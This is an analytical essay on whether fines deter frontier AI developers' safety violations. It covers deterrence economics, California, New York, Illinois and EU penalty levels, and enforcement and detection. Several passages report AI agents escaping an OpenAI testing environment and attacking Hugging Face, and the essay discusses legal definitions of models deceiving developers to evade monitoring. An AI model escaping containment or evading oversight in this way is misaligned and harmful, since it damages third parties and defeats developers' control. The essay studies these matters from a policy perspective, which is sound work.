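# Whether fines deter AI developers' safety violations when they carry no reputational cost

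## What the question asks

Deterrence means discouraging people and organisations from breaking a rule by threatening a penalty. Governments have long used financial penalties to deter companies, and in 2025 California's legislature extended them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A financial penalty takes money from a company, and it may also lead people to think worse of the company, buy less from it or refuse to work for it. The question is whether a fine still changes what a powerful AI developer does if the company keeps its customers, its investors and its good name.

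### Fines, restitution and disgorgement

A fine is a sum that an offender pays to the state for breaking a rule, whether the law calls it criminal, civil or administrative. For example, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lets the state's attorney general sue a large AI developer for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This is also a fixed fine, meaning one whose amount or ceiling is a set sum regardless of the offender's gain or turnover. The total rises with the number of violations a court counts, but a developer that earned a billion dollars from a violation faces the same ceiling for it as one that earned nothing.

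Restitution means compensating those harmed for their losses, as when a developer covers a hospital's cost of rebuilding a database that the developer's software corrupted. Disgorgement means giving up the profit from a violation, as when a developer hands over what it earned by releasing a model before finishing the tests required by law.

These sums can differ greatly for the same conduct. Suppose a developer saves $5 million by skipping a compulsory safety assessment, and nothing goes wrong. The developer owes no restitution, because nobody lost anything. Disgorgement would cost it the $5 million, if a court could trace the saving. A fixed fine would cost it the amount the legislature set, which might be more than the saving or far less.

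California is asking for most of these at once. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on 16 November 2026 over an incident in July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had left an OpenAI testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation he proves, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, disgorgement, and injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

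The legal labels fit the definitions only roughly. A customer who bought a subscription because of a false safety claim has paid OpenAI money that a court could order it to return. Hugging Face's repair costs are also a loss, but OpenAI never received that money, so an order to return what the company acquired may not cover them. Damages come closer to restitution in the full sense. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a suit in which Florida's attorney general asked in June 2026 for damages, disgorgement and fines of up to $10,000 per violation. That case concerns ChatGPT's effects on the public rather than the special duties of frontier developers.

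### Deterring the offender and deterring the others

Specific deterrence is a penalty's effect on the later conduct of the company that paid it, and general deterrence is its effect on everyone else who could commit the same violation. If California wins, specific deterrence would show in how OpenAI contains its next experimental models, and general deterrence in how Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX contain theirs. Those four have reason to watch, because in the same month Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) named them together with OpenAI in a suit over incidents in which AI models acted without human control. As the title suggests, the plaintiffs in that suit want court orders rather than fines.

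Specific deterrence is easy to overstate, because the event that leads to a fine can itself change the company. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, the company had strengthened safeguards since the July incident, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. If so, OpenAI did all this before any court had ordered it to pay anything. The prospect of a fine may have contributed, since Bonta's office had announced a formal investigation in September, but so may embarrassment or alarm at what the agents had done. If OpenAI were fined in 2027 and had better containment in 2028, an observer would have to separate these causes before crediting the fine.

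For the worst harms, general deterrence probably matters more. A fine imposed after a catastrophe may change the company's later conduct, but it comes too late to prevent the harm. Fines can help prevent such harms only if companies expect them and take more care beforehand.

### Two meanings of "no reputational cost"

Reputational loss is what a company loses when its counterparties (the customers, investors, employees and suppliers who do business with it) offer it worse terms because of its misconduct. *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, a study of companies that falsified their accounts, treats this loss as the fall in the present value of a company's future cash flows when investors, customers and suppliers change their terms of trade. Stigma is the moral condemnation that a sanction expresses or causes, whether or not that condemnation costs the company money.

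The legal scholar Edward Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, distinguishes stigma from purely reputational sanctions by motive. Members of a community impose stigma to punish a wrongdoer. A purely reputational sanction occurs when trading partners learn something unattractive about a company and protect themselves, without intending to punish it. He thinks this second mechanism is more plausible in commercial markets with many participants, because deliberate punishment burdens the punisher and each participant would rather leave it to the others. This problem doesn't arise when a buyer avoids a bad supplier, because the buyer is acting in its own interest.

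Stigma and reputational loss can each occur without the other. If a bank launders money, politicians and newspapers may condemn it, but its depositors' savings are as safe as before, so they have no selfish reason to ask for better terms. The bank then suffers stigma without reputational loss. The reverse can happen when a manufacturer delivers poor parts because good ones are expensive to make and the contract is hard to enforce. Buyers offer less for the next batch, even if none of them thinks the manufacturer is wicked.

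OpenAI has been publicly condemned. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), Bonta spoke of developers' "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks by their models. When he sued, he blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. These statements don't show that any customer has asked for a lower price or a stronger guarantee. Anyone who claims that a fine "carried no reputational cost" therefore has to say whether they mean that counterparties kept their terms or that nobody condemned the company. In the first case, the company has only the payment to set against its gain. In the second, its managers may come to regard the fine as an ordinary expense.

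### What counts as a safety violation

A safety violation is a breach of a legal safety duty, whether or not harm follows. A usable list comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The duties fall most heavily on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and that together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company risks a fine if it does any of the following:

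- It fails to publish or send in a required document. The main one is its safety framework, the written procedures by which it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk.
- It publishes a framework and then does not follow it.
- It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, about how it manages that risk, or about its compliance with its own framework. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.
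- It fails to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

This law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

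A violation is different from an accident. A developer that never publishes a framework commits a violation even if nothing goes wrong. If another developer follows its framework fully, loses control of a model anyway and reports the event on time, it has had an accident without violating any of these four duties.

The attack on Hugging Face falls between the two. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a break-in that injures nobody and does modest damage probably fits none of them. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. So a developer could very publicly lose control of its models and not have to report it to the state,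 unless the models had also deceived it in this way. Legislators chose some of this narrowness. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they amended the bill to limit certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm.

The distinction matters for deterrence because a fine can only influence choices. Nobody has claimed that a person at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face, but people there did choose how to isolate the test environment and how closely to watch it, and the state's case rests on those choices. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks and broke its own internal policies. OpenAI has described the attack as a "warning shot" and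 as evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

Both descriptions could be true, because a company can make an event likely without directing it. But how courts distinguish accidents from violations will affect what fines can do. If they excuse every such event as an accident, developers have little reason to fear a fine for weak containment. If they treat every accident as a violation, a careful company is fined for bad luck, and extra care protects it less than it should.

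### Whether the supposition holds

The assumption that a fine does not harm a developer's reputation may be true for some violations and false for others. The best reason to take it seriously is a pattern that Iacobucci reports from earlier empirical work. Several researchers concluded that companies suffer significant informal losses when they wrong someone they deal with, but not when they harm people who have no dealings with them (third-party harm). Much of what frontier safety law is meant to prevent is third-party harm. The victims of an engineered disease or a cyberattack on a hospital may never have bought anything from the developer.

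The same OpenAI case also gives a reason to doubt the assumption that fines carry no reputational cost. Besides the attacks on outsiders, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled its own customers about its safeguards. As counterparties, misled customers have a selfish reason to trust the company less. The assumption could therefore hold for the break-in but fail for the false statement, even though both belong to one episode and might end in one judgment.

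Enforcing a fine for a hidden violation can create the reputational loss that the supposition rules out. Anyone can see that a framework is missing from a developer's website, but incidents are harder to discover. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a confidential channel for reporting them to the state, and the law exempts the reports from public-records requests. Customers cannot react to an incident they never hear about. But to collect a fine, the attorney general has to bring a civil action, and that may be how customers first learn what happened.

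The size of the fine can also change how much a violation reveals about a company, as Iacobucci shows with a simple model. Some companies can comply with a law more cheaply than others, and buyers prefer to deal with those companies but can't tell which they are. A company complies if doing so costs less than the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it) plus the future profit it would lose by looking bad to buyers.

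To illustrate the result with invented numbers, suppose compliance costs the low-cost company 2 and the high-cost company 10. Later profits are 20 for a company buyers know to be low-cost, 12 for one they know to be high-cost, and 16 if they cannot tell which it is.

With an expected penalty of 1, the low-cost company complies, since its compliance cost of 2 is less than the penalty plus the 8 it would lose in reputation. The high-cost company violates, since 10 is more than 9. Its violation shows buyers which type of company it is, and it loses 8 in reputation. If the expected penalty rises to 7, the high-cost company also complies, because 10 is less than 7 plus the 4 it would lose by going from unknown to known as bad. Buyers can no longer tell the companies apart, and the reputational stake has fallen from 8 to 4. The larger fine improves conduct in this example but shrinks the reputational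 sanction. Iacobucci's general result is that a larger fine can either increase or reduce the reputational sanction.

In a third case, compliance is so expensive and the fine so small that every company violates, so buyers learn nothing about any one company from a violation. Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. If he is right, customers have learned little that would make them switch to a rival. However, Iacobucci built the model for wrongs against trading partners, so it applies more directly to misleading safety claims than to attacks against outsiders.

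### The five parts of the problem

Whether a fine deters violations when it doesn't harm the company's reputation depends on several factors that can vary separately. One is the size of the fine relative to what the company gains from the violation. Another is the probability that the company will have to pay, since the state must discover the violation, prove it and collect the money. The question assumes that the fine does no reputational harm, and evidence from other industries can show how often that is true. Deterrence also depends on whether people inside and outside the company see the fine as a judgment that the conduct was wrong or as a fee for permission to do it.

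The last part of the question concerns the people who decide. A company pays the fine, but particular managers chose to skip the test or keep the experiment running, and their interests can differ from the company's. Shareholders may bear the cost while the manager responsible keeps a bonus for an early release. The Florida Office of the Attorney General is trying to address this problem in its suit against OpenAI by asking the court to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for harm to Floridians, in addition to whatever the company has to pay.

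## How large a fine must be, and what AI laws charge

The standard way to calculate how large a penalty must be comes from the economist Gary Becker. His *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968) treats crime like any other risky choice, which people make when they expect to gain more than they lose. This is a more reasonable first approximation for a company deciding whether to release a product before finishing a safety test than for impulsive crimes such as bar fights, where it is doubtful.

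### Becker's calculation

Suppose a company cares only about money. Let b be its gain from a violation, p the probability that it ends up paying, F the fine and R the reputational loss. The company complies when

p × (F + R) > b

The left side is what the violation costs on average, and the right side is what it brings in. If there is no reputational loss, R is zero and the condition becomes p × F > b. Dividing both sides by p shows that a fine deters only if F is greater than b/p.

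To deter a violation worth $10 million to a company, a fine must exceed $10 million if the state always catches the company and collects. The fine must exceed $20 million if the state succeeds half the time, and $200 million if it succeeds one time in twenty.

A smaller fine can deter a violation if the company would also lose business when the violation is exposed. Suppose a violation is worth $10 million to a company, and the state has a 50% chance of catching and fining it. If exposure would also cost the company $15 million in lost business, a fine just above $5 million is enough to deter the violation. Without that loss, the fine has to be just above $20 million, about four times as large.

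The inequality assumes that a company is indifferent to risk and pays the fine without delay. Becker also considered other attitudes to risk. Offenders who dislike risk respond more to a larger fine than to a proportionate rise in the chance of paying it, and offenders who enjoy risk do the opposite. Delay increases the fine required. Deterring a company that gains today, pays three years later and discounts future money at 10% a year takes a fine about a third larger than b/p.

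### Harm, gain, turnover or a fixed sum

Becker wanted to minimise the total cost of crime, including the cost of enforcement, rather than deter every offence. This makes the harm done the natural basis for a fine. If a violation does harm h and is punished with probability p, a fine of h/p makes the expected penalty equal to the harm. A company then violates the rule only when its gain exceeds the harm it causes.

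A fine equal to the expected harm divided by the chance of being fined is hard to set for violations that usually cause no harm but might occasionally cause a catastrophe. Suppose that skipping a test raises the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. The expected harm is $10 million, so if the chance of being fined is 20%, the fine should be $50 million. A developer that gains $30 million by skipping the test would still skip it, since its expected penalty is only $10 million. If skipping the test instead raises the chance of an accident by ten percentage points, the fine should be $500 million, and the same developer would comply because its expected penalty is $100 million. Nobody can reliably tell these two cases apart before an accident. The state could instead wait and charge for the harm that actually occurs, but the company might then be unable to pay.

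Letting a violation go ahead because the company gains a lot from it is also a problem, since the company's gain can exceed society's. An early release may earn a developer $30 million mostly by taking customers from a rival, in which case society gains much less than that.

A gain-based fine doesn't require an estimate of harm. It is set at a multiple of what the company made, and it deters if that multiple is greater than 1/p. At p = 0.2, the fine has to be more than five times the gain, or more than four times if the court also orders disgorgement. US federal criminal law has a rule of this kind, which allows a court to fine an offender up to twice the gross gain or twice the gross loss, whichever is greater. A fine of twice the gain, with nothing else to pay, deters only if the company expects to pay it more than half the time.

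A gain-based fine is hard to set because someone has to measure the gain. For a skipped test, a court would need to know when the developer would otherwise have released the model and how many customers it would have had by then, and the developer holds most of that evidence.

A turnover-based fine, set as a percentage of the company's annual sales, doesn't require a court to measure harm or gain. It roughly assumes that the same violation is worth more to a company that sells more. That seems about right for an early release of a main product, but the assumption works badly for a company whose value lies mostly in the future. Anthropic had revenue of $41 million in 2023, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Three per cent of that is about $1.2 million, which is very little for a company that was already competing to build the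 most capable models.

A fixed fine is the easiest to write and administer. It deters a violation when the gain, b, is less than the expected fine, p × F, which does not grow with the company. At p = 0.2, a $1 million fine deters gains below $200,000. Better enforcement can raise p only to 1, so even if the state caught every violation and always collected, a single $1 million fine could not deter a violation worth $2 million.

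### What the laws charge

American states have chosen fixed maximum fines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows up to $1 million per violation, but the amount depends on severity, so a court may well order less. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators responded to the bill's opponents by cutting the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the annual revenue at which a company counts as a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million.

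Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. That version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for any later one, according to the penalty clause reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026). Hochul had already negotiated changes with legislators, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the final version, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, the maximum fines are $1 million and $3 million. They apply to much the same list of violations as California's.

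New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says that the state has opened its registration portal and that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and the same effective date of 1 January 2027. The maximum fines match New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. Under the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly, a developer that fails to get the audit faces the same fine as one that hides an incident. Operating a large frontier model without a current disclosure statement carries a separate penalty of $1,000 a day, or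 $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid fees.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks its duties. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026.

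New York legislators have drafted a RAISE Act 2.0, one of two American proposals that would fine developers by the day. According to the business news site PYMNTS, it would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. A repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million. The bill would also extend the law to any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, which would bring in companies with large budgets but few sales.

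The other proposal is a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced in 2026 (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). Its penalty would reportedly be $250,000 per violation per day.

Neither proposal is law, and a different federal bill could weaken existing state laws. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October that Congress had yet to pass any federal AI law, and that a draft bill Anthropic was showing to legislators would override certain state laws, including California's.

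SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and the fine for a later violation at 30%. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the caps would have started at about $10 million and $30 million, the same figures as in the first version of New York's RAISE Act. Under SB 1047, however, the caps would have risen with the cost of computing power. A developer that used $1 billion of it to train a model could have been fined up to $100 million for a first violation.

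SB 1047's penalty would have applied only to a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. This matters for deterrence because a developer that skipped a test might have owed nothing if no such harm or threat resulted.

### A hypothetical week's head start

To see whether these sums are large enough, suppose a developer can release a model a week early by skipping a required test, and the model raises its revenue by 5% during that week. Suppose also that the developer has a one-in-five chance of having to pay a fine, and that no customer or investor would treat it differently afterwards. The 5% and one-in-five figures are invented.

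We can use Anthropic's revenue as an example because its prospectus is public. OpenAI has filed for a share listing only confidentially, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* (2026). Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 as $11.56 billion. Using this figure doesn't imply that Anthropic has skipped a test.

That comes to about $889 million a week, and 5% of it is about $44 million. Dividing by 0.2 gives a minimum fine of about $222 million. The $1 million fine deters gains below $200,000, which is what Anthropic was taking in every two and a quarter minutes.

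Revenue overstates the gain, because serving more customers costs money. Anthropic's operating income in that quarter was $974 million, or about 8% of revenue. If the extra sales earned only that average margin, the gain would be about $3.7 million and the minimum fine about $19 million.

But the average margin is probably too low for this purpose, because it deducts researchers' salaries and other costs that don't rise when a model goes on sale a week early. Financial Express reports computing and infrastructure costs of $8,945 million for the first half of the year, or about 55% of revenue. Subtracting only those costs from the extra sales leaves a gain of about $20 million and a minimum fine of about $100 million. Even these figures may be too low, since some of the computing presumably went into training models rather than serving customers.

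The example may also understate the gain, because a customer who arrives a week early may stay for years. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, a rise of 45% in three months. That is about 2.9% a week. If skipping the test moved the company's whole growth path forward by a week, revenue would be about 2.9% higher in every week that followed. Over a single quarter of that size, the extra revenue would be about $490 million, and the fine would have to be nearly $2.5 billion. That assumption is extreme, since much of a company's growth doesn't depend on the date of one release, but it shows that the size of the fine needed depends heavily on how long a lead lasts.

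On the simpler estimates, the minimum fine is between $19 million and $222 million. The next table compares that range with the maximum fines set by law. It assumes that a court imposes the maximum for one violation, that p is 0.2, and that a daily fine runs for the seven days of the head start.

| Law or bill | Highest fine | Status in December 2026 | Largest gain it deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | In force | $200,000 |
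| New York RAISE Act, final version | $1 million; later violations $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | $200,000; $600,000 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million; later violations $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | $200,000; $600,000 |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of the previous year's turnover, or €15 million if higher | In force | About $28 million, on Anthropic's 2025 revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, as first signed | $10 million; later violations $30 million | Replaced before taking effect | $2 million; $6 million |
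| RAISE Act 2.0 | $7 million; later violations $21 million | Proposal | $1.4 million; $4.2 million |
| Warner–Schatz–Kim bill | $1.75 million | Proposal | $350,000 |
| California SB 1047, for a model with $100 million of computing | $10 million; later violations $30 million | Vetoed in 2024 | $2 million; $6 million |

None of the three state laws sets fines close to what deterrence would require, even on the lowest estimate of the gain from a violation. On that estimate, the fine must be at least $19 million. The first version of the RAISE Act would have met this minimum for a repeat violation, with a fine of $30 million, and so would RAISE Act 2.0, by a smaller margin.

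The state fines are also too small for smaller developers. A company just over the $500 million revenue threshold takes in about $9.6 million a week. Five per cent of that is about $480,000, so the minimum fine on the revenue measure is $2.4 million. A $1 million fine would be large enough only for a company with revenue below about $208 million, and the laws exempt companies of that size from these penalties. California's original $10 million fine would have been large enough for companies with revenue up to about $2.1 billion.

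The EU result is closer, and it depends on the year. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4,585 million, so the highest fine the Commission could impose in 2026 is about $138 million. That is enough if the gain is $20 million, but not if it is $44 million. Because the ceiling is based on the previous year's turnover, it lags when a company grows tenfold in a year. If Anthropic's revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches the third quarter's, its revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and the ceiling in 2027 will be about $1.5 billion. That would be enough in every version of the test except the extreme one.

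At p = 0.2, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover deters any gain below 0.6% of annual turnover. If a head start raises a company's revenue by 5%, each week of it is worth about 0.1% of annual turnover, so the fine would deter a head start of up to about six weeks. For companies with steady sales, this limit is the same whether they sell $1 billion a year or $100 billion.

The violation considered so far brings in a lot of money and is fairly easy to hide, but some duties in the state laws are different. Writing and publishing a safety framework might cost a large developer a few hundred thousand dollars in staff time (another invented figure), and anyone can see whether the document is on its website. With p close to 1, a $1 million fine easily makes publication the cheaper choice. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting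 point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The states' fines may be adequate to get documents published, but they give developers much less reason to do what the documents promise when a release date is at stake.

### How courts count violations

The table is based on one violation, but a single decision can break several duties. A developer that skips a test may fail to follow its framework, publish an incomplete report on the model, and falsely state that it followed the framework. If a court treated these as three violations, the maximum fine would be $3 million in California. In New York, a first offender would face up to $7 million: $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other two. Illinois would add $7 million. The total of $17 million would deter gains of up to $3.4 million if the company expected to pay either in all three states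 or in none. That is slightly below the lowest estimate of the gain in the example.

Fines would total $222 million only after 223 violations in California or 75 in New York. The penalty clauses don't specify whether each model, each false statement or each day counts as a separate violation, so the courts will probably have to decide.

Counting violations per model helps only a little, because a developer that skips tests on ten models commits ten violations but also gets ten head starts. If each early release is worth $44 million and each violation carries a $1 million fine, the gain is still 44 times the fine. The ratio improves only in states that charge more for later violations, where nine of the ten would carry the $3 million ceiling.

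Counting violations per customer could increase a fine far more. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from OpenAI under the state's general law on unfair competition. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 customers who had read a false safety claim, the total would be $250 million, compared with the $1 million in SB 53. Because the number of customers tends to rise with a company's sales, the total would tend to rise with sales too, as a turnover-based fine does. Counting per customer wouldn't help with a skipped test that the developer never mentioned to anyone.

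The total of a daily fine depends on when a court decides the violation ended. If it ended when the test would have ended, RAISE Act 2.0 allows only the $7 million in the table for a first violation. If it continues for as long as the untested model is on sale, the fine passes $222 million after 223 days, or after 75 days at the rate for a repeat violation. Under the Warner–Schatz–Kim bill, the fine would take almost two and a half years to reach that amount. If the state discovers the skipped test a year after release and a court counts every day, RAISE Act 2.0 would allow a fine of $365 million, which is enough to deter the violation even on the revenue measure.

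Charging by the day also gives a company a reason to stop violating the law. A developer that has missed California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident has already risked the $1 million fine, and on the simplest reading of the law, another month of silence adds nothing to it. If the fine were $1 million a day, with a one-in-five chance of paying, each further day of silence would have an expected cost of $200,000. Some secrets are worth more than that, but a daily fine would at least push the company towards reporting late rather than not at all.

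Raising the fine can also lead developers in the American states to promise less, because they largely decide what they have to do. California's SB 53 sets no particular standards for what a safety framework must promise, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company facing a $222 million fine for skipping a test it had promised could therefore either run the test or stop promising it. Avoiding the test this way is harder in the EU, where the AI Act itself requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them.

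## The chance of being caught and made to pay

The one-in-five chance of paying in the last section was invented, and nobody has measured the real figure for frontier developers. In Becker's calculation, the chance of paying matters as much as the size of the fine. But criminologists who study real offenders generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more reliably than the severity of the punishment.

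### Certainty and severity

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed this evidence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). Crime tends to fall when police concentrate patrols on the few places where most of it happens, while longer prison sentences have much weaker effects. In one study that Nagin discusses, the economists David Lee and Justin McCrary found that young offenders in Florida hardly reduced their offending when they turned eighteen and began to face adult sentences.

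Nagin says that the evidence is about the chance of arrest, and that researchers know much less about the chance of punishment after an arrest. Longer sentences probably deter people so little partly because the extra years in prison lie far in the future. Another likely reason is that someone who is arrested can lose a job or their family's respect, whatever a judge decides later.

The harm an arrest does, apart from any sentence, matters here because it is the individual's version of reputational loss. Becker's condition for deterrence is p × (F + R) > b, where p is the chance of being penalized, F is the fine, R is the reputational loss and b is the benefit of the violation. A 10% rise in p increases both the expected fine and the expected reputational loss, while a 10% rise in F increases only the expected fine. If R is zero, the two changes deter a risk-neutral company equally. So certainty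 may lose some of its advantage over severity when a violation doesn't damage a company's reputation.

Severity should also matter more to companies than to street offenders, because companies have lawyers who know the maximum fine and accountants who can plan for a payment three years away. The weakest deterrent effects in Nagin's review came from lengthening prison sentences that were already long. A $1 million fine is very small for a company with revenue of hundreds of millions of dollars a week, so his review gives little reason to think that raising it would be useless.

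On the other hand, the managers who make the decision are individuals, and a fine that comes after they have changed jobs may not worry them much. The finding probably applies to companies too, but less strongly.

### How much misconduct stays hidden

Researchers can't directly count corporate frauds that go undetected. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales address this problem by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. These companies all had to find new auditors, who, along with investors and journalists, had good reason to scrutinize accounts that Andersen had approved. The chance of detecting fraud at these companies therefore rose sharply.

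For example, suppose that frauds are discovered at 6% of Andersen's former clients and at 2% of similar companies (invented figures). If the two groups were equally dishonest, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud in the Andersen group, then ordinary scrutiny catches one fraud in three. The three economists' actual estimate for large American companies is also about one-third.

That estimate is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because the extra scrutiny presumably missed some frauds too. It would be too low if Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest, but the economists found no sign of this in earlier records.

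Nobody has a comparable natural experiment for AI safety violations. Securities fraud eventually costs investors money, and auditors have to examine a listed company's accounts every year. A skipped safety test may have no victim and no outside examiner, so I expect skipped tests to be detected less often than fraud. I expect a higher detection rate for an attack that leaves traces on somebody else's servers.

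### From the violation to the payment

A developer pays a fine only if six things happen in order, starting with detection, and different people can observe each of them.

| Step | Who can observe it |
|---|---|
| Someone notices the violation | Staff and the developer's own monitoring; sometimes a victim, or a reader of the developer's published documents |
| Someone reports it | The person reporting and the authority |
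| An authority investigates | The authority and the developer, unless one of them announces it |
| The authority proves a breach | The parties, and usually the public |
| The fine survives an appeal | The parties, and usually the public |
| The state collects the money | The treasury and the developer |

The chance that a developer pays a fine is the product of the chances at each step, so it falls quickly as steps are added. If each of the six steps has an 80% chance of success once the one before it has succeeded, the developer pays 26% of the time. If the chance that someone notices the violation is one-third instead, as with the frauds, the developer pays 11% of the time, and the fine needed to deter a $10 million gain rises from about $38 million to about $92 million.

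Even the developer may not notice a violation. According to the California Department of Justice, OpenAI says it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI then had to search its records for other incidents. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that the search meant analysing about 50 petabytes of data with some 7,000 processors, cost more than $500,000 a day and could take months. By the end of September, OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of unauthorised activity.

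Two days of that search cost as much as the highest fine for one violation of California's SB 53. The law's 15-day reporting deadline also starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't search for incidents may never have to report any. A company that cared only about fines would have little reason to search.

Auditors could notice violations that the public can't. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers give assessors more access, they can influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the highest level, which isn't yet feasible. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should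 therefore catch missing procedures more easily than deliberate lies.

Employees are the people most likely to see violations. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced who had exposed frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, 7%. In health care, where whistleblowers can claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%.

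SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and report a violation, but it offers them no reward for reporting. California Attorney General Bonta has also publicly asked for information about cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

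The first public allegation under SB 53 shows how a violation can be easy to notice but hard to prove. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", and its safety framework required special safeguards to stop models with that rating from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

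OpenAI denied any violation. It said the framework required the safeguards only when high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The model, it said, had shown no such autonomy in its tests. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

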